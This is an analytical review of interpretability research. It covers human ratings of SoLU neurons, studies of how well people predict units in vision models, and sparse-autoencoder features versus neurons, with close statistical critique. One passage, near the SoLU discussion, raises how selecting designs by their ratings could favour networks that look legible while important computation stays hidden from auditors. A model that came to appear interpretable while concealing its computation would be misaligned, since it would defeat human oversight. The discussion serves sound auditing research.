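At the smaller sizes, the gain is too large to be explained by chance in which neurons the raters drew. The 64-layer result is much less informative, because it is compatible with both no gain and the full 25-point gain seen in smaller models.

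Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp drop in the benefit at around 50 billion parameters, the size of the 64-layer model. The benefit fell from 25 points to 9, a drop of 16 points with a standard error of 9.8 and an interval from −3 to 35. SoLU may help less in larger models, but these data don't establish it. Rating about 350 neurons from each 64-layer model instead of 60 would have given the study an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 16 points, and would have taken 12 to 23 hours at one or two minutes per neuron. A second training run of the same design might also produce a network with a different pass rate, and rating more neurons would not have reduced that source of error.

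If the drop is real, its cause is unclear. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes, or that something about depth or training weakens SoLU's effect. But if the concepts had become harder to recognise, one would expect the standard model's pass rate to fall too, and it hardly changed at 64 layers. The larger SoLU models also had a different design. To train them across many processors, the researchers split the softmax and the LayerNorm into blocks, so a neuron was compared only with others in its block. They saw no substantial effect from this in informal experiments.

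The control model's pass rate was about halfway between those of the standard and SoLU models, so the extra LayerNorm may account for some of the gain. This matters because the LayerNorm lets superposition back in. If the control rate was about 47%, LayerNorm alone added about 12 points, but with only 60 neurons the interval runs from roughly −5 to 30, and the further gain from SoLU is equally uncertain. LayerNorm could therefore have contributed none of the gain or nearly all of it.

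The gap between the designs was twice as large for the stricter rater, who was less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude from this that SoLU's advantage grows under a stricter standard. The raters saw text shaded by activation strength before LayerNorm, where SoLU makes small activations smaller, so a rater who penalises small activations will favour SoLU even if LayerNorm later restores them.

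### Features hidden in small activations

Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU networks have two tiers of features. Upper-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate the activations whenever they are present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and matter mainly when no upper-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales up what SoLU has suppressed, as it did with token B.

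To look for the lower tier, Elhage and colleagues compared examples at many levels of activation, before and after LayerNorm. One of them chose a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" and "right". The person sorting the examples was not blinded, and the test covered only one neuron in detail. The researchers still thought the effect was striking enough to be real, and they had a similar impression from a range of other neurons.

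A rater can therefore be right about a SoLU neuron's strongest activations and still miss much of what the neuron passes on. As in the earlier error-rate example, SoLU could raise the rates of both false and true passes. The study can't distinguish between them because nobody thoroughly examined a random sample of the rated neurons.

Coverage is also a problem, because nobody has measured how much of the network's behaviour depends on the lower tier. The drop in performance without LayerNorm gives a rough idea, since the model then performed like one 30% to 50% smaller. But that figure may overstate the lower tier's importance. SoLU without LayerNorm produces very small outputs whenever many neurons are active, which could make training harder even in a network with no superposition. The same ambiguity weakens the paper's argument that the recovery in performance when LayerNorm is added is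 evidence for the superposition hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues call that evidence circumstantial.

The one follow-up test of the hidden tier, a hackathon project on a one-layer SoLU model, found no evidence of it. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues looked for activations that were small before LayerNorm but had a large effect on the model's error when ablated after it. No such group stood out. They also looked for tokens where the MLP as a whole mattered although no single neuron was especially active, and found that LayerNorm did not scale these tokens up more than random ones.

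Bagiński and colleagues conclude that the question is unresolved, and their result is only weak evidence against hidden features. They worked quickly, used a limited set of prompts written by ChatGPT, and warn that their code may contain bugs. The first test could also easily miss a feature spread over hundreds of neurons, because ablating them one at a time would change very little.

### Why Elhage and colleagues still called it a gain

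Elhage and colleagues say that SoLU makes some features easier to find and probably makes others harder to find than in an ordinary network. Someone who looked only at SoLU activations might wrongly believe that they had seen every feature. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, because they had previously understood very few MLP features in any transformer. They had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer despite significant effort, but in SoLU models they quickly understood many neurons there.

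The paper's best evidence comes from a one-layer model. There, a neuron can affect the output only by directly raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens, so anyone can calculate its effects from the weights, setting aside LayerNorm. One neuron fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into random-looking letters and digits. Its weights raised the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered the scores of fragments of English. These effects match the description of when the neuron fires, which supports the interpretation much more strongly than a rater's verdict on top examples would.

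In larger models, they found different kinds of neurons at different depths:

- Early layers often assembled tokens into meaningful units. Three separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three fired on the English word.
- Middle layers held more abstract properties. One neuron seemed to fire on numbers only when they counted people.
- Late layers turned words back into tokens. One neuron fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, as the network would need to do to write "stragglers".

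These are selected examples, and the people who found them knew they were looking at SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues also had more practice reading neurons by the time they studied SoLU models. Still, even an incomplete map of this kind gives researchers an idea of what to look for at each depth.

Whether the gain helps an auditor depends on which features get their own neurons. *Anthropic's SoLU softmax linear unit*, a 2022 forum post, raised the question of whether these were the most common or important features. If they are only the most common, SoLU could make ordinary behaviour easier to read but leave rare behaviour in hidden features, where an auditor is less likely to look. A commenter on the post warned that methods like this one could favour networks that look simple on the surface while the important computation happens elsewhere. Training did not reward SoLU networks for looking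 simple to raters, so there is no reason to think they learned to mislead anyone. The danger is more realistic when researchers try many designs and keep the ones with the best ratings, because that selection favours any design that fools the raters.

Elhage and colleagues later raised a similar problem with their own metric. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning at all activations. Their doubts are strongest where researchers optimise for clean top activations. They now think the metric is probably a poor guide for architectural experiments that aim to produce neurons with a single meaning, such as their own rating study.

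Members of the same group then tried to make activations even sparser. Bricken and colleagues report that they had expected a network without superposition to be possible but to perform much worse, and thought it would still be useful for research. They even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, since no two neurons could combine to represent a feature, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, as one would expect from the earlier cross-entropy example. The group then turned to learning dictionaries from the activations of ordinary networks.

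### Attempts to repeat the comparison

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blinded comparison with human raters. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, proposed one in *200 COP in MI exploring polysemanticity and superposition*, a list of open problems from January 2023. He had already trained pairs of small models with one to four layers. The models in each pair started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order, but one used SoLU and the other GeLU. He had also built a website that shows the top activating examples for their neurons. Anyone could therefore have rated 60 neurons from each of two models in two to four hours. Nanda also asked for a better metric, calling the original somewhat limited.

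The public tracker for Nanda's problems lists no existing work on this comparison, or on a similar one between GeLU and ReLU. This is only weak evidence that no such work exists, since people may do it without registering it. The forum post already included a request for a larger sample in 2022, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap.

The nearest later test used a language model as the judge. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons, which the researchers then scored. Scores improved when they trained the explained models with different activation functions, and the accompanying paper credits one of its authors with suggesting a sparse function. This agrees with the SoLU result and supports the general claim that the activation function affects how easily neurons can be described. The test can't replace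 human ratings, particularly because GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

Other studies examined the internals of SoLU models without using ratings. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used a technique called stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a trained linear layer. If the second model can use what the first one computed, the combined model should make few additional errors. Joining SoLU's early layers to GeLU's late layers increased errors more than the reverse, and both combinations did worse than joining two GeLU models. The difference was hard to see in ordinary benchmark scores. The two designs therefore compute measurably different representations even when they perform equally well, so SoLU changed more than the appearance of the neurons. The experiment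 did not test which design people find easier to understand.

The choice of activation function also strongly affects toy networks. Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared ReLU with five alternatives, including SoLU. According to *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, a follow-up that tested 20 more functions, they found that SoLU enforced sparsity. The follow-up itself found that small changes in the function could produce very different amounts of superposition with little difference in error. This makes it more plausible that some designs are more legible than others at the same performance, although toy networks have none of the complicated features that make language models hard to read.

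Some researchers have relied on the original result. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for explaining neurons, used a SoLU model on the grounds that such models are easier to interpret because more of their neurons represent a single feature. The rating study supports only the weaker claim that more SoLU neurons appear to have a single meaning when a person briefly looks at their strongest activations.

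A repeat today would also need a new baseline. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an ordinary language model. He now estimates that about 70% of them have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports, based on a random sample of 500 neurons and with help from modern AI tools. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates about 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Zvi Mowshowitz cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models. Nanda's objection that Cammarata's standard is too loose applies to both newer figures.

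But the 1.7% and the 70% both describe GPT-2 XL, with the same architecture and weights. Better tools and a different standard raised its score by 68 percentage points, nearly three times SoLU's gain in the smaller models. If 70% of the neurons in a model without SoLU meet the new standard, SoLU can add at most 30 points, and it might add far fewer if the new tools already find the patterns that SoLU made easier to see.

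## Vision architectures compared by how well people predict their units

Premise 2 is that differences in ratings come from the architecture. The SoLU study kept almost everything except the activation function fixed, but only three people rated its neurons. In research on image models, hundreds of people have predicted how units respond to new images, but the networks usually differed in several ways at once.

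In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger and more accurate image models have more understandable units. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine models, and analysed the 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. Most of the units were channels of convolutional networks. A channel applies one small detector at every position in an image, and the unit's activation is the detector's average response.

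In each trial of the forced-choice task, participants used nine strongly activating and nine least activating images to choose between two new ones. The oldest model was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014 also known as InceptionV1. The others, up to 13 times its size, included newer convolutional networks and vision transformers. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs.

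None of the newer models beat GoogLeNet. When the examples were natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. These scores also depended on easy questions, in which the two new images were among the unit's most and least activating. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply, even when the correct image was at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

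The study also sampled different kinds of layer from different models. GoogLeNet's units came from the ends of its main blocks and the transformers' units from their MLPs, while other models' units also came from normalisation layers. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) found that the type of layer affects the score. They replaced the participants with a program that compares images by visual similarity, and its average scores for the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, without sampling particular layers, and GoogLeNet still came first. The choice of layers therefore doesn't seem to explain its high rank.

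### Chance levels that differ between models

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Julien Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment on two of the nine models to measure how often people choose correctly without understanding the unit. They replaced the strongly activating images with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. They kept the least activating images.

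| | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/32 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 46 |
| Score with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 58.1% to 62.0% | 51.3% to 55.9% |
| Score in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Points above the model's own baseline | 23 | 27 |

People beat 50% for both models by elimination, as in the earlier corn example. This worked better for ResNet-50. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the published ranking, from 83% against 80% in favour of ResNet-50 to 27 points against 23 in favour of ViT-B/32. (The rounded scores in the table give 26.4 points for ViT-B/32, not 27.)

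The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. Suppose that a person either understands the unit and answers correctly, or falls back on elimination and succeeds at the baseline rate *b*. If *u* is the share of trials with real understanding, then

score = *u* + (1 − *u*)*b*, so *u* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, almost a tie. The gap of three or four points after subtraction is also no larger than its margin of error, which is about 4 points if each of the four scores behind it has a margin of about 2. The control experiment is therefore good evidence against the published ranking but weak evidence for the opposite one.

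The automated version of the task has the same flaw. Let *q*⁺ be the correct image and *q*⁻ the wrong one, *E*⁺ the strongly activating examples and *E*⁻ the least activating ones, and *s* the average visual similarity. The program favours the correct image when

[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)] − [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻)] > 0

If *E*⁺ resembles both images equally, its two terms cancel, leaving *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻). This difference is positive whenever the wrong image looks more like the least activating examples than the correct image does, so the program can also succeed by elimination. This may partly explain why an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance.

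### Asking where a unit responds and what it represents

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaced the forced choice in its main experiment with pointing and free-text naming, which give participants no wrong image to eliminate. It compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images without labels.

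The units were sparse-autoencoder features from each model's final representation. To compare features with similar roles, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model and chose the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction on each one. Participants saw one synthetic image and nine natural images that strongly activate the feature, along with heatmaps of where it responds in them. They then either clicked on a new photograph or named the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

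Some features respond to a small patch of an image and others to most of it, so the researchers scored each click relative to the heatmap for that photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and *p*μ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

*s* = 0.5 · *p* / *p*μ, if *p* < *p*μ

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 · (*p* − *p*μ) / (1 − *p*μ), otherwise

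A click at the mean value scores 0.5 and a click at the peak scores 1. A click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75 if the feature is compact and its mean is at the 80th percentile, but 0.90 if the feature is spread out and its mean is at the 50th percentile.

The study uses 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks do not always average 0.5. For random clicks, *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p*μ. This is 0.50 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the compact one. Random clicking scores lower on compact features, so it can't explain why a model with compact features would score higher.

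Participants might do better than random clicking without using the hints. Most photographs show one main object, and always clicking on it might work well for features that matter for recognising that object. The study did not include a version of the pointing task with uninformative hints, so the effect of this strategy on each model's score is unknown.

The naming task produced two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine activating images, and its chance level is 0.19. Like other grades based on top examples, it can be high for an overly broad description. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

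### Supervised models scored highest

The table shows the results for the six models. The accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, come from a shorter account of the pointing experiment by Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
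|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing and on both naming scores. Raters were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. This is a problem for studies that ask raters only whether a unit makes sense. If their answers follow confidence more closely than accuracy, such a study of these six models could have ranked DINOv2 first.

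The size of ViT-B's lead in pointing depends on the heatmap method. Rescoring the same clicks with a different method cut its lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4 and put DINOv3 and CLIP ahead of ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. The evidence that people have more trouble locating features in those two models is therefore stronger than the evidence against foundation models in general.

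The dictionaries may also explain some of the differences between models. A second dictionary, trained from a different random start, had no close match for about half of the features from CLIP and DINOv3. But when the researchers kept only features with a match, no model's pointing score changed by more than 3.3 points. Differences in coverage are harder to rule out. ViT-B had the best ratings, but its dictionary accounted for only 72% of the variance in its activations, against 90% for SigLIP's, so those ratings cover less of the model.

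### Different training, same architecture

All six models are vision transformers, and the five larger ones are about the same size. The models differ mainly in training objective and data, with small differences in design, such as DINOv2's slightly smaller image patches. Architecture is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 15-point range in pointing scores among the five larger models.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) ran a more direct test in *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* They compared the original DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on human judgments of which images look alike. The architecture was the same, but the median pointing score rose from 71.2% to 86.8%. This 15.6-point gain is about as large as the range among the six models.

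After tuning, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. Its features looked more localised but less visually rich, so people may have found them easier to predict partly because they represented less. The same experiment included DINOv3, which had a pointing score of 78.1%. After allowing for differences between participants and between images, the analysis found no significant difference between DINOv3 and the original DINOv2, so a seven-point gap in pointing scores can be too small to separate two models.

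Training also affected the scores in the earlier studies. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine models, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a network. When participants saw synthetic images instead of natural ones, they did significantly better on this model than on an ordinary ResNet-50.

A network's score also depends on how long it has been trained. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automated score to a ResNet-50 after each pass through its training data. The score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as accuracy improved. That first-pass score was higher than the average for any of the 835 finished models, which ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. The researchers suggest that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones that people find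 harder to recognise.

Comparing two published models can't separate these influences. To attribute a difference to the architecture, researchers would need to train both designs on the same data, with the same objective and to similar accuracy, preferably several times each. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) say that the existing work comparing models is thin.

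### Locality as a predictor, with six models

The property that best predicted the ratings in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* was locality, the degree to which a feature responds to a confined part of an image. For a heatmap **x** with *n* pixels, the researchers measured it as

*H* = (√*n* − ‖**x**‖₁ / ‖**x**‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

Here ‖**x**‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values, and ‖**x**‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a four-pixel image, *H* is 1 if one pixel has all the activation, 0.59 if two pixels share it equally and 0 if all four do.

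Across the six models, average locality correlated at 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Locality plausibly helps people predict units, because a compact response shows them which part of the image to think about. DINOv3's training objective explicitly promotes local features, and DINOv3 outscored DINOv2 on pointing and, narrowly, on both naming scores.

But the correlation of 0.91 comes from only six models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 0.99 by the usual approximation. The study's main text also reports 27 correlations between a property of the models and one of the three ratings, so one or two would probably pass the 5% threshold by chance. Locality passed it for all three ratings, but the ratings are strongly correlated with each other.

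Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on single units in convolutional networks. They found no reliable relationship between a unit's score and how sharply its activation varied across the image, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. The two results are compatible, since the earlier study used the forced-choice task and compared units within each model. Locality might distinguish between models but not between units of the same model.

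The small sample also weakens the claim in the 2026 paper's title. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and pointing was −0.48, which was not significant, and the researchers conclude that performance does not predict interpretability. But with six models, the 95% interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are also consistent with a strong trade-off. The automated study found a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and its own score across 835 models, too many for chance to be a reasonable explanation. However, that score has the elimination problem, so this result isn't conclusive either.

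Results on human similarity judgments also make it harder to tell what causes high scores. Models whose similarity judgments matched people's on broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, tended to score higher on pointing. Agreement about fine visual details did not correlate with pointing scores. Yet DINOv2's score rose by 15.6 points after it was fine-tuned on judgments about fine details. The fine-tuning may have helped by making features more local, or the correlations across six models may have been misleading.

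### Neurons or dictionary features

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to comparing architectures. It studied two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs. The final version covers three experiments with 481 recruits, and participants rated either neurons or dictionary features.

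The researchers built their dictionaries with non-negative matrix factorisation, which is an alternative to sparse autoencoders and allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten features from the whole layer's activations on those images. They then chose the feature that was most often the strongest. The network's decisions depended on the chosen features at least as much as on the matching neurons.

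Participants did the forced-choice task, and the first experiment had the same elimination problem. In the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues made elimination harder by choosing the least activating images from the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones. If a unit responded to fish scales, for example, both groups of images could show fish.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary features | Gain in points |
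|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet50, matched objects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, matched objects | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

ResNet50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when the units were neurons. With dictionary features, ResNet50 was significantly ahead, by 3.6 points. Moving from neurons to features helped ResNet50 by 4.5 points more than it helped VGG16. The study's margins of error give a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.6 points for this difference, so the choice of unit affected the comparison by more than chance would explain.

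Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. They reused the formula for *H* to measure how concentrated each dictionary feature was in a single neuron. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. ResNet50 seems to spread its features over more neurons, so judging its neurons one at a time would make it look less interpretable than it is.

Two other studies found that ratings of a vision network depend on the choice of unit. *Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well the units in one layer of a convolutional network matched labelled concepts. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random rotations of them, which contain the same information, the measured interpretability fell, and larger rotations reduced it more. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), both the authors and 16 non-experts rated sparse-autoencoder features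 as more interpretable than neurons in every layer. However, in an exploratory test using the automated score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic advantage for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

ResNet50's lead over VGG16 is still uncertain. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and concluded that matching the objects had only partly solved the elimination problem. They didn't measure a baseline with uninformative images for either network. In the 2026 control experiment, which used the original task, the baselines of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 differed by 6.4 points, so a smaller baseline difference between ResNet50 and VGG16 could account for the 3.6-point lead.

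## Sparse-autoencoder features and ordinary neurons: changing the unit instead of the network

Researchers can raise the ratings of a network's units without changing the network. SoLU changed what the network computes, so raters saw neurons that an ordinary model doesn't have. With a sparse autoencoder, the network stays the same, but raters judge learned directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. High ratings for those directions are not evidence for any architecture, but they do suggest that developers can get readable units from an ordinary network, which gives them less reason to train an unusual one.

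### How a sparse autoencoder finds its units

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. An encoder turns each list of activations *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

*W* and *D* are learned matrices, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions. Training on 8 billion lists of activations adjusts all four to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

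‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, with *λ* setting the balance between them. Each column of *D* must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength.

In the earlier example, two neurons carried three features: chess, recipes and Korean text. With *λ* = 0.2 and *b* = 0, the following dictionary separates them.

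| Unit | Encoder weights | Encoder offset | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| chess | (0.9, −0.9) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| recipe | (−0.9, 0.9) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Korean | (1.31, 1.31) | −1.31 | (0.71, 0.71) |

A Korean page produces the activations (1, 1). The chess and recipe units both get 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the Korean unit gets 1.31 + 1.31 − 1.31 = 1.31, so the reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93). A chess page produces (1, 0), and only the chess unit fires, at 0.9. The Korean unit's top examples are almost all Korean, although neither neuron is specific to Korean.

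The chess unit's encoder weights differ from its direction. They subtract the second neuron's activation so that Korean pages don't activate the unit. Bricken and colleagues saw the same effect in real dictionaries, where the encoder weights of similar features diverge, which prevents crosstalk.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The Korean page came back as 0.93 instead of 1 because of the sparsity penalty. If one feature is present at strength *s*, the best value for *f* minimises (*s* − *f*)² + *λf*, which gives

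*f* = *s* − *λ*/2

Every strength is therefore too low by *λ*/2, and a feature weaker than *λ*/2 is set to zero. This error, called shrinkage, happens even when the dictionary contains exactly the right directions.

The other source of error is a feature that has no unit in the dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and wrote the activations as *x* = *x̂* + *ε*(*x*), where *ε*(*x*) is the error. They kept this error in their circuits as an extra component. It is a list of numbers that changes with every input, and nobody has a description of it to rate.

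The size of the error depends on how one measures it, because an error that leaves out little of the variance can still leave out a large part of what the network uses. In one layer of Pythia-70M, the dictionary for the MLP output captured 99% of the variance but recovered only 88% of the performance that the model loses when that output is set to zero. In the previous layer, the dictionary captured 85% of the variance and recovered 95% of the performance.

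Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 features and recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to performance, while a dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. But larger dictionaries take longer to rate. At two minutes per unit, rating the 512 neurons would take 17 hours, the smaller dictionary about 137 hours, and the larger one nearly 4,400 hours.

The missing features are also probably rarer than the ones already found, because larger dictionaries kept turning up rarer features. This matters most to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

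### Features against neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid a weakness of the SoLU study, which concentrated on top activating examples, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, sampled from all of them, and asked whether each interval fitted the overall interpretation of the unit.

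The rubric awarded points for four main things:

- the rater's confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strong activations fitted it (0 to 5)
- how well the tokens that the unit made more likely fitted it (0 to 3)
- how specific it was (0 to 3)

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, with a maximum score of 14. A score above 8 meant, very subjectively, that the unit was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 because he could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12.

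This is a much better test of whether a rating tracks what a unit does than the yes/no verdict was, because it covers weak activations and effects on the output. But there was only one rater, and he may have been able to guess which units were features, since dictionary features fire on far fewer tokens than neurons typically do. The researchers also left out 460 of the 4,096 features: 168 that never fired and 292 that fired on less than one token in a million and had other odd properties. Almost none of those 292 seemed interpretable. These weaknesses could not plausibly account for the whole gap between a median of 12 and a median near 0.

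Features also did better than neurons in an automated test, in which Claude read a description of each unit and then guessed which of several tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, and chance was 50%. Correcting these scores for guessing, as for the vision models, gives 48% and 16%.

The detailed study of single features is more convincing than either average. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The researchers searched for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. The feature is spread over many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1, so someone reading the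 neurons one by one would have missed it. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

Even this feature misses some Arabic script. It doesn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. An auditor given the correct label "Arabic script" would therefore expect the feature to fire in places where it doesn't.

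The result may not extend to other models. Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with few neurons and trained it on 100 billion tokens, partly because they hoped long training would produce cleaner features in superposition. Its median neuron may be much harder to read than the median neuron of a large model.

### Ratings rise when the features matter to the task

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate units from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers, but they were machine-learning researchers recruited from the Slack channel of ARENA, a community of people interested in AI safety. For each unit, the raters saw shaded passages, the tokens that activated it most strongly, and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. They wrote a description of the unit before rating it.

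Some units were sampled at random. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effect on either choosing a verb that agrees with its subject or classifying a person's profession from a biography.

| How the researchers chose the units | Dictionary features | Single coordinates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 32.6 | 20.2 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 | 32.1 |
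| Largest effect on classifying professions | 81.5 | 36.0 | 45.5 |

Choosing features by their effect on the profession task raised their rating by 28.7 points, more than the 20.2-point advantage of random features over random coordinates. This is encouraging for premise 3, because it suggests that features that carry a behaviour can be easier to read than a typical feature. Ratings of random features may therefore be a poor guide to the features an auditor will meet.

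The increase for verb agreement is less certain. If the ratings of single features had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 30 features would have a standard error of about 5.5, so a rise of 9.5 points could be partly chance. Raters also often described a feature by its subject matter, such as text about politics, when it responded to a grammatical property, such as plural nouns. A grammatical feature could therefore get a high rating and a wrong description. This is less of a problem with features for professions, which may be one reason they scored so well.

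The comparison with coordinates is weaker evidence about neurons than it appears, because Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate, whether or not a nonlinearity precedes it. Their dictionaries covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, none of which has a privileged basis. In the BERT study, coordinates of this kind did no better than random directions. The 20-point difference is good evidence that learned directions are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones. Bricken and colleagues' comparison is the relevant one for neurons, because their units came from the MLP activations after the ReLU.

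### Later studies compared dictionaries with each other

Once researchers had settled on dictionaries, they mostly used human raters to check that a new type of autoencoder was no harder to read than the old one. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) removed shrinkage by separating deciding whether a feature is present from estimating its strength. Raters who didn't know which type of autoencoder each feature came from judged sets of 150 and 192 features, and found the two types similarly interpretable. If the 342 features were split evenly between the types and about half were judged interpretable, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the raters' judgments could have missed a moderate advantage for either type.

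*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) then compared Gated autoencoders with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Five raters found features from all three designs similarly interpretable, so the choice among them is unlikely to explain a large difference between two networks' ratings.

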